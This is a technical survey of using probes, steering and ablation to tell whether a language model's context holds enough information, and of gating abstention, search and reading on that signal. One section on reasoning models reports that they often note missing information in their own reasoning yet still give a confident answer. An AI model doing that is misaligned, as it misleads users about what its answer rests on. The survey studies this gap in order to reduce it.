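In a conversation, the missing information may come later. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task one piece at a time. In one, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, gives a quarter away and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to work out how much money she raises. Each turn counts as insufficient until the user has supplied every necessary piece. The other tasks were writing small Python functions and writing sentences from data.

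Probes trained on single questions did not transfer to conversations. At the middle and late layers, where they worked best on single questions, their AUROC on conversation turns was 0.20–0.55 in three of the four models tested. An AUROC of 0.20 is worse than guessing because the probe usually scores insufficient turns above sufficient ones, and recalibration can't fix that ordering. In the first layer or two, the AUROC was 0.77–0.85, but part of that signal came from surface features of the text. Even with the best layer for each model, the probes indicated that the model had enough information one or two turns too early on average.

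Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached 0.925–0.935. A turn's position relative to the length of the conversation gave 0.934 on its own, because the context is more likely to be sufficient at later turns. When Kamiński and colleagues compared only turns with the same turn number, the probes averaged 0.79–0.81, and a classifier using the words of the user's messages got 0.79. The activations contain information about sufficiency, but there is no evidence that they add anything to what the user's words provide.

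The model's own replies may be part of the difficulty, since they are in the context from the second turn on and single-question contexts contain none. Removing the replies raised the single-question probe's AUROC for Granite from 0.789 to 0.829, but a large gap remained.

### Whether a probe can beat a prompt

Kamiński and colleagues also used the probes as gates to make a model abstain. For single questions, they trained each gate on other kinds of missing information and replaced the model's answer with an abstention when the predicted probability that the context was insufficient reached 0.5. They counted a response as correct if the model abstained on an unanswerable question or answered an answerable one correctly.

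| | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| Probe gate | 0.589 | 0.525 | 0.609 | 0.515 |
| Prompt that invites abstention | 0.636 | 0.611 | 0.663 | 0.582 |

The gate helped every model, but adding one line to the prompt helped more. The main problem was again the threshold. In Qwen and Granite, the two models that Kamiński and colleagues examined in detail, the gate fired on 94–99% of the mathematics problems and on none of the SQuAD questions. Within a dataset, the scores ranked questions better than chance in seven of eight cases. Trying other thresholds did not make the gate match the added prompt line in either model, but each trial used one threshold for all the datasets. No single threshold can suit both mathematics and SQuAD when the mathematics scores lie almost entirely on one side of it and the SQuAD scores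 on the other.

The probes used for conversations were trained on other conversations, so the threshold was less of a problem. When the gate fired, the model asked a clarifying question, and a simulated user replied with one piece of the missing information if the question asked for it. The table shows how often the model completed the task correctly.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral |
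|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.764 | 0.598 | 0.506 | 0.811 |
| Probe gate | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.584 | 0.853 |
| Gate with the true labels | 0.721 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.861 |
| Gate that fires at random | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.300 | 0.584 |
| Recap of all the user's messages | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.631 | 0.856 |

The context was insufficient on 74–88% of the turns where the probe fired, compared with 54–58% for a gate that fired equally often at random. But compared with using no gate, the probe gate significantly improved results only for Granite and Gemma, and it made Qwen's results worse. Restating all of the user's messages before the final answer worked significantly better than the probe gate for Qwen and Granite.

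A better probe would have changed little, because a gate that used the true labels instead of the probe did at most 0.08 better. In the muffin conversation, the gate wrongly let Qwen answer at the third turn, and it gave $144. When the user later mentioned the quarter that Maria gives away, Qwen corrected the answer to $108. Early answers like this one did little harm overall. For each model, conversations with an early answer ended correctly at a rate within 0.04 of the rate for the rest.

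## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A probe that passes every test so far shows that the activations contain information about sufficiency. The model may still not use that information when it writes its reply. Researchers test this by changing the activations while the model runs and checking whether the replies change.

### Projecting, pushing and removing

A direction can predict sufficiency without affecting anything the model does. It can also change the model's behaviour when someone pushes activations along it, even if the model doesn't normally rely on it. To show that ordinary behaviour depends on the direction, one has to remove it and check whether the behaviour changes.

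Let h be an activation and v a direction of length 1. Projection computes the score h · v and leaves the model alone. Steering replaces h with

h + αv

where α sets the size and sign of the push. It changes every example's score by exactly α. Ablation replaces h with

h − (h · v)v

which sets every example's score to zero and changes nothing at right angles to v.

The direction (0.6, 0, −0.8) from the first section has length 1. The question about the whales had the activation (2, 5, −1) and a score of 2.0, and the question about the treaty's name had (1, 5, 2) and a score of −1.0. Steering both with α = −3 gives (0.2, 5, 1.4) and (−0.8, 5, 4.4), which score −1.0 and −4.0. Both scores now indicate an insufficient context, but they are still 3 apart. Ablating the direction from the original activations instead gives (0.8, 5, 0.6) and (1.6, 5, 1.2), which both score 0.

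Steering along v should raise or lower abstention on both sufficient and insufficient contexts. If sufficiency affects the reply only through v, ablating v should make the model abstain equally often on both.

| Test | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | The activations contain something correlated with sufficiency | Whether later layers use it |
| Steering | A push along v can change the reply | Whether the model relies on v when nobody pushes |
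| Ablation | The reply depends on something along v | Whether that something is sufficiency |

Steering along a direction can change a behaviour even when ablating that direction does not. In experiments on refusal and sycophancy in several model families, some directions could be used to detect and steer the behaviour, but projecting them out did not stop it. One possible reason is that a fitted direction mixes something the model uses with something that only accompanies it. Suppose the model uses only the first of two coordinates, and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Adding 5 times the direction raises the first coordinate by 3, which may be enough to change the reply. But ablating the direction from the activation (2, 0) leaves (1.28, −0.96), so the first coordinate keeps 64% of its value.

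If ablating v doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may still use the information. When one ablates v only at the last prompt token, attention heads in later layers can read the same information from the question's tokens. Ablating v at every token and in every later layer is a stronger test.

The choice of direction also affects what ablation removes. The two ablated activations above still differ, and a classifier with the weights (0.8, 0, 0.6) would score them 1.0 and 2.0. Ablating a logistic probe's direction usually leaves a difference between the class averages. Ablating the difference of means makes the averages equal, and by Belrose's argument no linear score can then beat a constant guess on the examples used to compute them.

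Zero is also an arbitrary value for the score. If ordinary examples all score around 20,000, setting the score to zero moves them far from their usual range. Replacing h with h − (h · v − m)v, where m is the midpoint between the class averages, removes the differences between examples along v while keeping their scores near typical values.

### Pushing towards and away from abstention

Lavi and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B at the layer and token they had selected for each dataset. Their direction points towards insufficiency, so a positive α should make the model abstain more often. The prompt still invited the reply "unanswerable", and GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply was an abstention.

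| α | Abstention, insufficient contexts | Abstention, sufficient contexts |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |
| 0 | about 64% | about 14% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

The middle row is an estimate from the unsteered models' replies to the same prompt on the test questions. The 64% is the average of their published abstention rates, and the 14% follows from those rates and the F1 scores. The steered rates come from validation questions.

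At α = 2, the models abstained almost as often when the answer was in the passage as when it was missing. At α = −2, the odds of abstaining were seven or eight times lower than the estimated odds without steering, for both kinds of context. This is roughly what one would expect if steering moved the model's cut-off for abstaining without changing its ability to tell the contexts apart. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over two models and four datasets.

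The units of α are unclear. The paper describes the added vector as normalised, so α = 2 would mean adding a vector of length 2. This is plausible for Llama, whose scores lie roughly between −2 and 2. But Gemma's classification thresholds range from about 14,000 to 40,000, on scores that also use a normalised direction. Adding a vector of length 2 would hardly change activations that large, yet steering had a sharp effect on Gemma too.

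At least for Gemma, α probably multiplies the full difference of means, which Lavi and colleagues added when they selected the directions. If so, α = 1 moves the average sufficient example to the average insufficient one, and α = 2 moves it twice as far, past most insufficient examples. Someone repeating the experiment could avoid this ambiguity by stating each push as a multiple of the distance between the class averages.

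Lavi and colleagues describe the experiment as "adding or ablating" the direction, but the negative pushes subtract a fixed amount from every activation instead of removing its component along v. The results therefore show that the direction can control abstention, but they do not show whether the models need it to decide when to abstain.

They also don't compare their directions with random ones of the same length. Adding a random direction would probably not raise abstention to 96.8%, and because positive and negative α have opposite effects, disruption alone is unlikely to explain the whole result. It could still explain part of the drop in abstention at α = −2, because GPT-4o mini was instructed to count any reply that was not an explicit abstention as an attempt to answer, which would include garbled text.

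Large pushes can break the model's replies, and a keyword check can mistake broken replies for abstentions. Du and Hu steered Mistral-7B on SQuAD questions and first detected abstentions by keyword. At the largest push, their direction appeared to produce 34 percentage points more abstentions than a random direction, but 66% of the steered replies had broken down into repetition or nonsense. Under stricter rules that counted broken replies as failures, the effect was 4 points.

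### Judgement or a tendency to abstain

The steering results fit two accounts of what the direction represents. It may represent the model's judgement that the passage lacks the answer, which later layers turn into an abstention. Or it may represent a tendency to abstain, which can arise from that judgement or from other causes.

Three facts favour the judgement account. Lavi and colleagues computed the candidate directions from labels for the passages, without looking at the model's replies. The directions transferred well between passage datasets once the thresholds were reset. In most cases they also detected insufficient contexts better than the models' own replies did, so they picked out many that the models went on to answer. This last fact is weaker evidence, because a direction that tracked a graded tendency to abstain could also rank contexts well if the model's cut-off for abstaining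 was too high.

The steering score supports the abstention account because it favoured directions that made the model write "unanswerable". The prompt also linked insufficiency with abstention, so the average difference between sufficient and insufficient contexts probably includes preparation for the reply. Steered models also abstained even when the context contained the answer. But they would do the same if steering made them wrongly judge the context insufficient, so the steering results don't show which account is right.

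Ablating the same direction would also not show whether it represents the model's judgement of whether the context suffices or its tendency to abstain. If the judgement affects the reply only through that tendency, removing either one would stop the model from abstaining selectively.

One can separate the accounts by reversing the instruction, so that the model is asked to reply "skip" if the passage contains the answer and to give its best guess if it does not. The direction should still come from the original prompt, and the test should include only questions on which the unsteered model follows the reversed instruction.

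| If the direction carries | Sufficient contexts under the new prompt | Effect of a push towards "insufficient" on them |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement of sufficiency | Score as sufficient | The model answers |
| A tendency to abstain | Score as insufficient | The model still replies "skip" |
| The word "unanswerable" | Depends on how close that word is to being the reply | The model may write "unanswerable" |

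The middle column can be tested without steering. If the scores track sufficiency, the AUROC should stay well above 0.5 under the new prompt, and if they track abstention, it should fall below 0.5. If the direction mixes the two, the AUROC could land near 0.5. Steering under the reversed prompt would also need random pushes of the same length, several doses and a check for garbled replies. The model may not produce "Skip" through the same mechanism as an ordinary abstention, so the test is worth repeating with other replies.

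Another approach is to build a separate direction for each account. One could take only insufficient contexts and subtract the average activation when the model answers from the average when it abstains. Both groups have the same label, so the difference reflects behaviour. One could then compare sufficient with insufficient contexts among those the model answers, which holds behaviour fixed. If the two directions differ, ablating each in turn would show which one the replies depend on. The separation would be imperfect, because the insufficient contexts on which the model abstains may also be the most obviously insufficient.

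### Erasing the signal in Flan-UL2

Slobodkin and colleagues ran an early removal test in 2023. They used LEACE, a method by Belrose and others that makes a label impossible to predict with a linear classifier while changing the activations as little as possible. For two classes, it replaces h with

h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · Δμ)] Δμ

where μ is the overall average activation, Δμ is the difference of means and w = Σ⁻¹Δμ is Fisher's direction. In other words, it measures the signal along Fisher's direction and subtracts the matching amount along the difference of means. Afterwards the two classes have the same average.

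They fitted the erasure to the last layer of Flan-UL2 on SQuAD training questions, using the prompt that did not mention abstaining, and applied it at the first generation step on the test questions. The F1 for recognising unanswerable questions, judged from the model's replies, fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The word-overlap F1 on answerable questions fell much less, from 94.1 to 91.8, so the first drop was not simply the result of general damage to the model.

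According to the published scores, Flan-UL2 abstained on about a third of the unanswerable questions before the erasure and a little under a fifth afterwards. Almost all of the remaining abstentions were still on unanswerable questions. If the model had relied only on the erased signal to decide when to abstain, it would then have abstained about equally often on answerable and unanswerable questions.

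The selectivity that remained could have several sources. The erasure applied only to the first generation step, so later steps could still use the information. The model may also encode answerability in a way that no linear classifier can read. The guarantee covers only the 800 examples used in the fit, so some linear signal may have survived in new questions.

The experiment shows that Flan-UL2's replies depended partly on the linear signal, which steering alone could not have shown. But the last layer feeds almost directly into the probabilities of the next word, so anything that makes the model more likely to start an abstention shows up there. The result therefore fits both the judgement account and the abstention account. We could learn more by repeating the erasure at a middle layer of a current model, and under the reversed prompt.

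### Encoding without abstaining

Llama 3.1 8B shows a large gap between what a model's activations contain and what the model does. On SelfAware, a linear probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. The table shows each group's average position along the difference of means at the same layer, with positive values on the answerable side.

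| Question | Model's reply | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Answered | 1,696 | 1.43 |
| Answerable | Abstained | 641 | 1.56 |
| Unanswerable | Abstained | 252 | −1.47 |
| Unanswerable | Answered | 780 | −1.82 |

This direction does not represent a tendency to abstain. The score depends almost entirely on the label and hardly at all on the reply. Among the unanswerable questions, those the model answered scored slightly further on the unanswerable side than those it abstained on. The model also abstained more often on answerable questions (27%) than on unanswerable ones.

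This experiment doesn't settle what information Lavi and colleagues' directions encode. They chose their directions by steering and used passages, which SelfAware lacks. SelfAware's vocabulary cue may also account for part of the direction found here. The experiment did not intervene on the activations, so it cannot show whether the model used the signal.

Some of the behaviour may also be reasonable. A model that abstains on an answerable trivia question may not know the answer, and one that replies to a philosophical question may be discussing it without claiming to settle it. A small language model sorted the replies into answers and abstentions, and only 15 replies were checked by hand.

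Du and Hu combined probing with interventions, mostly on prompts that break a rule of mathematics or Python. Models often answer such prompts anyway, for example by giving 0 for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Du and Hu wanted to know whether the models failed to detect the problem or detected it but didn't act on it.

The recognition direction, which separates impossible from valid prompts, overlaps little with the direction behind refusals of harmful requests once the variation among answerable prompts is removed. By itself, this is weak evidence of a fault in the model, since there is no obvious reason why the model should represent a request for an undefined cotangent similarly to a request for help with a crime.

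Du and Hu made a fairer comparison using only impossible prompts, about 50 for each of eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they subtracted the average activation for prompts the model answered from the average for prompts where it pointed out the problem. This behavioural direction had an average cosine of 0.38 with the recognition direction. The true overlap may well be higher, because a direction computed from 50 examples is very noisy, and noise pulls a cosine towards zero.

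They then steered four models along the recognition direction. Adding it to valid prompts should make the model wrongly report a problem, and subtracting it from impossible prompts should make the model stop reporting one. The table gives the share of replies that changed in the expected way, minus the share that changed under a random vector of the same length, in percentage points. Each figure is for the best of four steering strengths, so it is somewhat optimistic.

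| Model | Mathematics, adding | Mathematics, subtracting | Code, adding | Code, subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

Effects this large show that the direction can influence whether a model reports a problem. But the doses ranged from 5 to 40 standard deviations of the scores, which took the activations well outside their usual range. In the weaker cases, the text often broke down before the dose was large enough to change many replies. With Qwen3-14B on mathematics, for example, subtracting the direction worked best at a dose where 60% of replies were broken.

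The method worked less well for missing information. The unsteered models almost never abstained on SQuAD questions paired with passages that lacked the answer. This left 0 to 4 usable abstentions per model, too few to measure whether steering could reverse them. Adding the direction to answerable questions raised abstention by 4 to 24 points more than adding a random one. This is some evidence that a recognition direction can affect abstention in the setting relevant to context sufficiency, but it is much weaker than the evidence for mathematics and code.

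Du and Hu conclude that the models detect impossible prompts but do not reliably abstain from answering them. One of their results also makes it harder to explain the direction as a learned tendency to abstain. In six base models, which had not been instruction-tuned, a direction separated impossible from valid mathematics prompts with an average AUROC of about 0.98. The signal was therefore present before the stage of training that usually teaches a model to decline requests.

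### Models that write down the gap and answer anyway

In reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, the gap can be visible in the written reasoning. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, gave two such models questions that lacked a necessary condition, including mathematics problems and medical cases. Another language model read the reasoning and judged whether the tested model had recognised that something was missing. The table compares the rate of recognition with the rate of abstention in the final answer.

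| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, noticed | Abstained | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, noticed | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3% | 18.6% | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| Prompt to check for missing information | 56.5% | 52.7% | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| Training that rewards abstention | 64.7% | 52.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Training to judge first, then solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

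The original models abstained in only about 40% of the cases where they had noted in their reasoning that information was missing. That judgement was already in the text the model was continuing, so the gap between recognising and abstaining cannot be due to a probe reading something the model had no access to. The gap is still not evidence about a direction in the activations, because Gu and colleagues measured recognition only from the written reasoning.

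The last row comes from a method that trains the model to begin by stating whether the question is answerable, and to stop reasoning if it is not. Noticing and abstaining agree almost perfectly, partly because the training rewards replies that match the stated verdict. The rise in abstention from 18.6% to 88.5% for the DeepSeek model is more informative. But the method also reduced correct answers on questions with enough information, from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for the Qwen model.

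The prompt result suggests a simpler explanation for much of the gap between noticing missing information and abstaining, which is that a model that fills in the information with an assumption may be following its best guess about what the user wants. Telling the models to check for missing information, and to say so if they found any, raised abstention to over 90% of the cases where they had noticed the problem. An instruction to reply "unanswerable" had a similar but smaller effect on Lavi and colleagues' models, raising their average abstention on insufficient passages from about 38% to 64%. Experiments on whether a model uses its sufficiency signal should therefore tell it what to do when information is missing, because a failure to abstain could otherwise reflect the instructions as much as anything inside the model.

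## Using the score to stop reading, search again or abstain

A sufficiency score can be useful even if the model doesn't use it when answering. A program running alongside the model can compare the score with a threshold and then stop feeding in text, run another search or replace the answer with an abstention. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

| Use | When the probe reads | Cost of a score that is too high | Cost of a score that is too low |
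|---|---|---|---|
| Stop reading | After each part of a long text | The model misses later evidence | The model reads text it doesn't need |
| Search again | After each batch of results | The model answers without a needed fact | An extra search, perhaps with distracting results |
| Drop noise | After each chunk, scored separately | A useless chunk stays in | The model loses a needed chunk |
| Abstain | At the end of the prompt, or during reasoning | The user gets an unsupported answer | The user loses a correct answer |

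### Stopping partway through a text

Roy Xie and colleagues built the first kind of system in *Knowing When to Stop*. It works as a loop:

1. Split the text into ten equal parts, and give the model the question and the first part.
2. Take the outputs of the five attention heads that best predict sufficiency, and average the scores of four classifiers fitted to them.
3. If the average reaches the threshold, stop and answer from the text so far.
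4. Otherwise add the next part and repeat. If the score never reaches the threshold, the model reads everything.

The model stores its earlier computations, so it processes each token only once. The question comes before the text, so the activations for the text can depend on the question.

These classifiers use the outputs of selected attention heads rather than the whole residual stream. A head's output contributes to what its layer adds to the stream. In Llama-3.2-1B, it has 64 coordinates, compared with 2,048 for the stream. Xie and colleagues chose the heads with linear probes, but some of the final classifiers are decision trees, so the combined score isn't a projection onto a direction. Its success is only indirect evidence for a sufficiency direction.

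The table compares this system with a method that asks the model after each part whether it has enough information. F1 measures how well each method classified the partial texts, and accuracy is the share of questions the model then answered correctly.

| Model | F1, asking | F1, probes | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, asking | Accuracy, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.6 | 88.3 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |
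| Mistral 8B | 69.7 | 89.8 | 37.2 | 30.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.3 | 87.2 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1 | 91.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 59.5 |

A separate 1B model, fine-tuned to make the same judgement, had an F1 of 79.5. Averaged over the four models, the probes reduced the number of tokens by a factor of 1.33 and raised accuracy from 37.9% to 39.2%, a relative increase of 3.4%. The accuracy gain comes entirely from the two larger models. With 60 test questions per dataset and no confidence intervals, it could be due to chance and is less certain than the reduction in tokens.

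Saving tokens doesn't always save much time. On texts of roughly 10,000 to 40,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-14B took 9.0 seconds per question with the full text and 8.1 with the probes. Asking the model whether it had read enough took 10.5 seconds but gave the highest accuracy, 37.6% compared with 36.5% for the probes. For texts of about 1,000 tokens, reading everything was faster than stopping to check.

### What the position of the answer teaches the probe

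Xie and colleagues labelled a partial text insufficient until it included the part containing the answer, and sufficient from then on. For questions that combine several facts, the label changed at the last part needed. A sufficient partial text is therefore always longer than an insufficient one from the same document, so length is a clue to the label.

The answers are spread roughly evenly through the texts. If the spread were perfectly even, one tenth of the texts would be sufficient after the first part, two tenths after the second, and so on. A score equal to the fraction read would then have an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Calling every text sufficient from the fourth part onwards would give an F1 of 78, close to the fine-tuned classifier's.

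The clue is weaker in practice, because a model that has read 500 tokens has no access to the number that remain. The probes also beat this rule by 9 to 13 points, so they probably detect more than length. Computing the AUROC separately after each part would test this, because it holds the fraction read constant.

The labels also mark a text as sufficient once the answer appears, even if the sentence that connects the answer to the question comes later. If nobody has marked the answers, another model can supply the labels. With labels from GPT-4o, F1 fell only from 88.3 to 84.6 for the 1B model and from 89.8 to 87.0 for the 8B model.

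F1 for separate partial texts doesn't measure how often the loop stops too early. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 5% of insufficient texts, and the answer is in the sixth part. The loop makes five checks before reaching it, so if the errors were independent, it would stop early 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% of the time. Overlapping texts tend to produce similar errors, so the real figure should be lower, but measuring it requires running the whole loop. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) likewise separates score quality from the first threshold crossing, which determines when a system that searches repeatedly stops.

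### Deciding whether to search

A search system must also decide after each batch of results whether to stop or search again. *HALT* (2026) notes that stopping early can miss a needed fact, while continuing takes more computation and can bring in distracting text. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a benchmark in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered without enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

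In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used probes for a related decision, whether to call a tool. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed without one. A logistic probe read the last prompt token at every layer, before any search. The program then began the model's reply with a sentence announcing either a direct answer or a tool call, and the model continued the reply.

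This probe predicts whether the model can answer unaided, so it is a correctness probe. It can't show whether retrieved text suffices, because nothing has been retrieved yet. Across six models, it had an AUROC of 0.89–0.96 on a benchmark of arithmetic, factual and procedural tasks, and the method cut tool calls by 38% but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

The AUROC was lower on question-answering datasets. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B with a probe trained on each dataset and with one transferred from the tool benchmark. It also gives the number of searches, with accuracy in brackets, for the default prompt, a prompt that required tool use, and the probe trained on that dataset.

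| Dataset | AUROC, own probe | AUROC, transferred | Default prompt | Mandatory-tool prompt | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.75 | 0.73 | 263 (44.8%) | 252 (44.8%) | 248 (42.0%) |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.79 | 344 (69.6%) | 289 (68.8%) | 275 (69.2%) |
| HotpotQA | 0.80 | 0.74 | 802 (26.0%) | 367 (26.0%) | 404 (28.8%) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.80 | 0.80 | 670 (36.4%) | 312 (36.0%) | 297 (39.2%) |
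| Bamboogle | 0.80 | 0.68 | 188 (25.4%) | 78 (30.2%) | 87 (34.9%) |
| MuSiQue | 0.64 | 0.70 | 829 (19.6%) | 362 (20.4%) | 431 (20.4%) |

The probe roughly halved the number of searches on the last four datasets, but the mandatory-tool prompt saved about as many. On HotpotQA, the count of 404 comes from the lowest threshold tested, which sends the most questions to the search tool. Most of that saving therefore probably came from the added sentence, not from the probe's choice of questions. The probe's accuracy was sometimes higher, but each test set had at most 250 questions, and the table uses the threshold that gave the best test results on each one.

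The tool benchmark, where Sun and colleagues used different signals to choose the opening sentence, provides better evidence for the probe. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% when they asked the model whether it could manage without tools. But much of the probe's signal may just reflect how hard the task is. At about 0.46 calls per task, a probe trained only to separate easy from hard tasks reached 82.2%, compared with 84.8% for the original probe.

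A probe used to decide whether to search again would have to be run on the prompt after each batch of results, and it would need more careful labels. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* counts an early stop as safe if the model can already give the reference answer. Those labels record whether the model can answer correctly rather than whether the context is sufficient, so they don't suit a system that must cite its evidence.

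### Dropping chunks before the model answers

In *END*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a probe to remove distracting text. They split the input into chunks, attach the question to each and run the chunks in parallel through the model up to layer 13. A logistic probe scores the last token of each chunk's prompt. They keep the highest-scoring 30% of chunks, join them and run the full model on the result.

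This method needs only a ranking, so a shift that affects every score equally doesn't change which chunks it keeps. But it keeps 30% of the chunks even when none contains the answer, so it can't be used to decide when to abstain. It also scores each chunk separately, so it may discard one that is useful only in combination with another.

The probe relied on the question. The top 30% of chunks included the useful one 96–100% of the time when the question came after the chunk, as in training, and 68–98% of the time when it came before. When Jin and colleagues removed the question, the rate fell to 25–36%, about what random selection would give.

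The effect on answers was mixed. On an artificial task with very similar distractors, the probe raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 7% to 68%, while asking the model about each chunk gave only 20%. For the Qwen and Mistral models, asking did better than the probe (89–90% against 78–79%). On ordinary questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, dropping chunks changed F1 by −4.2 to +3.7 points and improved it in five of nine comparisons. For Llama-3-8B, the method was slower than normal reading at 4,000 tokens (1.5 seconds against 1.2) but about twice as fast at 32,000.

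### Abstaining in the middle of reasoning

A program can also use a probe to interrupt a reasoning model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, did this for mathematics problems that lacked necessary information or were otherwise flawed. At the end of each segment of reasoning, a probe estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable, averaged over all the tokens so far. The probe reads the output of one layer's attention before the model adds it to the residual stream.

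If the probability passes a threshold, the program stops the reasoning early and adds an instruction not to assume anything unstated and to reply "I don't know" if the solution depends on missing information. The model still writes the response, so it can answer a question that the probe wrongly flagged as unanswerable. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

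| Model | No intervention | Asking during reasoning | Probe | Probe, early stop only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 53.1 | 60.9 | 26.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 41.6 | 73.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 67.3 | 75.3 | 59.2 |

The probe was a better trigger than asking the model for an answer partway through and checking whether it was "I don't know". It also did little harm to accuracy on answerable questions, which changed by between −2.4 and +0.7 points. But more than half of the gain in abstention disappeared without the added instruction. The original prompt already included instructions not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing, so the later instruction probably helped because of its timing or firmer wording.

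*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared the probe method of Liu and colleagues with a firmer opening prompt, which warned that information might be missing and instructed the model to stop and abstain as soon as it noticed a gap. On 1,000 held-out questions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking had an abstention accuracy of 0.794 with this prompt, compared with 0.792 for the probe method. A version of the model fine-tuned to reason efficiently about missing information reached 0.834. Its rate of needless abstention was also lower than the probe method's, at 18.4% compared with 33.3%.

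This result comes from one small model, and the questions involved false premises and matters of opinion as well as missing information, a mix that may be hard for a single probe to cover. Still, it shows that a good prompt can remove the probe's advantage.

### How often an alarm is right

In most of the datasets used to test these probes, about half of the contexts are insufficient. Insufficient contexts may be much rarer in a system with good retrieval. If so, a larger share of the contexts that a probe flags as insufficient will actually be sufficient.

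Suppose a probe flags 85% of insufficient contexts (its recall) and wrongly flags 15% of sufficient ones. If a fraction q of the contexts are insufficient, the share of flagged contexts that really are insufficient is

precision = 0.85q / (0.85q + 0.15(1 − q))

The table works this out for 1,000 contexts.

| | Half insufficient | A tenth insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient contexts flagged | 425 of 500 | 85 of 100 |
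| Sufficient contexts flagged | 75 of 500 | 135 of 900 |
| Precision | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Insufficient contexts among those not flagged | 15% | 1.9% |

The probe separates the two kinds equally well in both columns, so its AUROC is the same, about 0.93 if the scores are Gaussian with equal spread. That is typical of the better results for passages. Raising the threshold in the second column could restore precision to 0.85, but recall would fall to about 0.35.

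Whether a precision of 0.39 is acceptable depends on what the system does when a question is flagged. If it searches again, it makes 135 unnecessary searches to catch 85 real gaps, which may be worthwhile. If it abstains, it withholds answers to 135 questions that the context could have supported. Assuming the model would have answered those 135 correctly and the other 85 wrongly, abstaining is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least 1.6 times as bad as a lost correct one.

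The same arithmetic applies to stopping partway through a text. If the answers are evenly spread through the texts, only a tenth of the texts are sufficient after the first of ten parts. A classifier that accepts 85% of sufficient texts and 15% of insufficient ones would be wrong 61% of the times it stopped there. The loop should therefore require a higher score at the first few checks, or use a probability calibrated separately for each check.

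### When to ask the model instead

Asking the model whether the context suffices is the obvious choice when its activations are unavailable, as they usually are to customers of a closed model. Another model can also monitor the written reasoning. In *SOMA*, Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a fast classifier to detect when a reasoning model identified missing information but kept working towards an answer. Reminding the model, and stopping it if it continued, raised abstention by 17 and 21 points in two models.

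Asking the model is also better than using a probe when the system needs to know what is missing. In *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (2026), a prompt lets the model continue searching only if it can name a specific missing fact or write a query for it. A single score can't provide the fact or the query, and Uyar's probe could barely distinguish missing evidence from misleading evidence.

Large models are better than small ones at judging whether their context suffices. In *Knowing When to Stop*, probes beat the models' own judgments by 36 points of F1 for the 1B model but by only 8 or 9 for the two largest. Those two models' final accuracy was nearly the same with either method. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that a prompt describing when not to answer increased abstention in both standard and reasoning models. In Kamiński and colleagues' experiments, adding a line to the prompt worked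 better than a probe gate on single questions.

A probe is more attractive when the model is small, when the system checks many times per question, or when someone needs to set the abstention rate precisely. Sun and colleagues found that their probe added less than a millisecond per check, whereas asking the model takes another round of generation each time. Before choosing a probe, it is worth comparing it with a good prompt at the same number of searches or abstentions.

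### What to monitor after deployment

The simplest measure to track is the share of contexts the probe flags. In the example above, this share is 22% when a tenth of the contexts are insufficient and 50% when half are. A jump from 22% to 50% could mean that retrieval has got worse, or that a new kind of document has shifted the scores. Splitting the share by document source helps locate the change, but finding its cause requires people to label a sample of recent contexts.

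That sample should include contexts that the probe did not flag. Checking only the flagged ones measures precision but not how many insufficient contexts the probe missed. Finding the missed ones can require checking many contexts, because if only 1.9% of unflagged contexts are insufficient, a random sample of 200 would contain about four. Sampling more heavily just below the alarm threshold finds more of them, but any estimate of the overall rate must then correct for the uneven sampling.

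It also helps to run a small random sample of questions both with and without the intervention. Qian and colleagues set their threshold by counting the tasks the model got right alone but wrong after an intervention. Comparing that count on live questions with the number of errors the intervention prevented shows whether it still does more good than harm.

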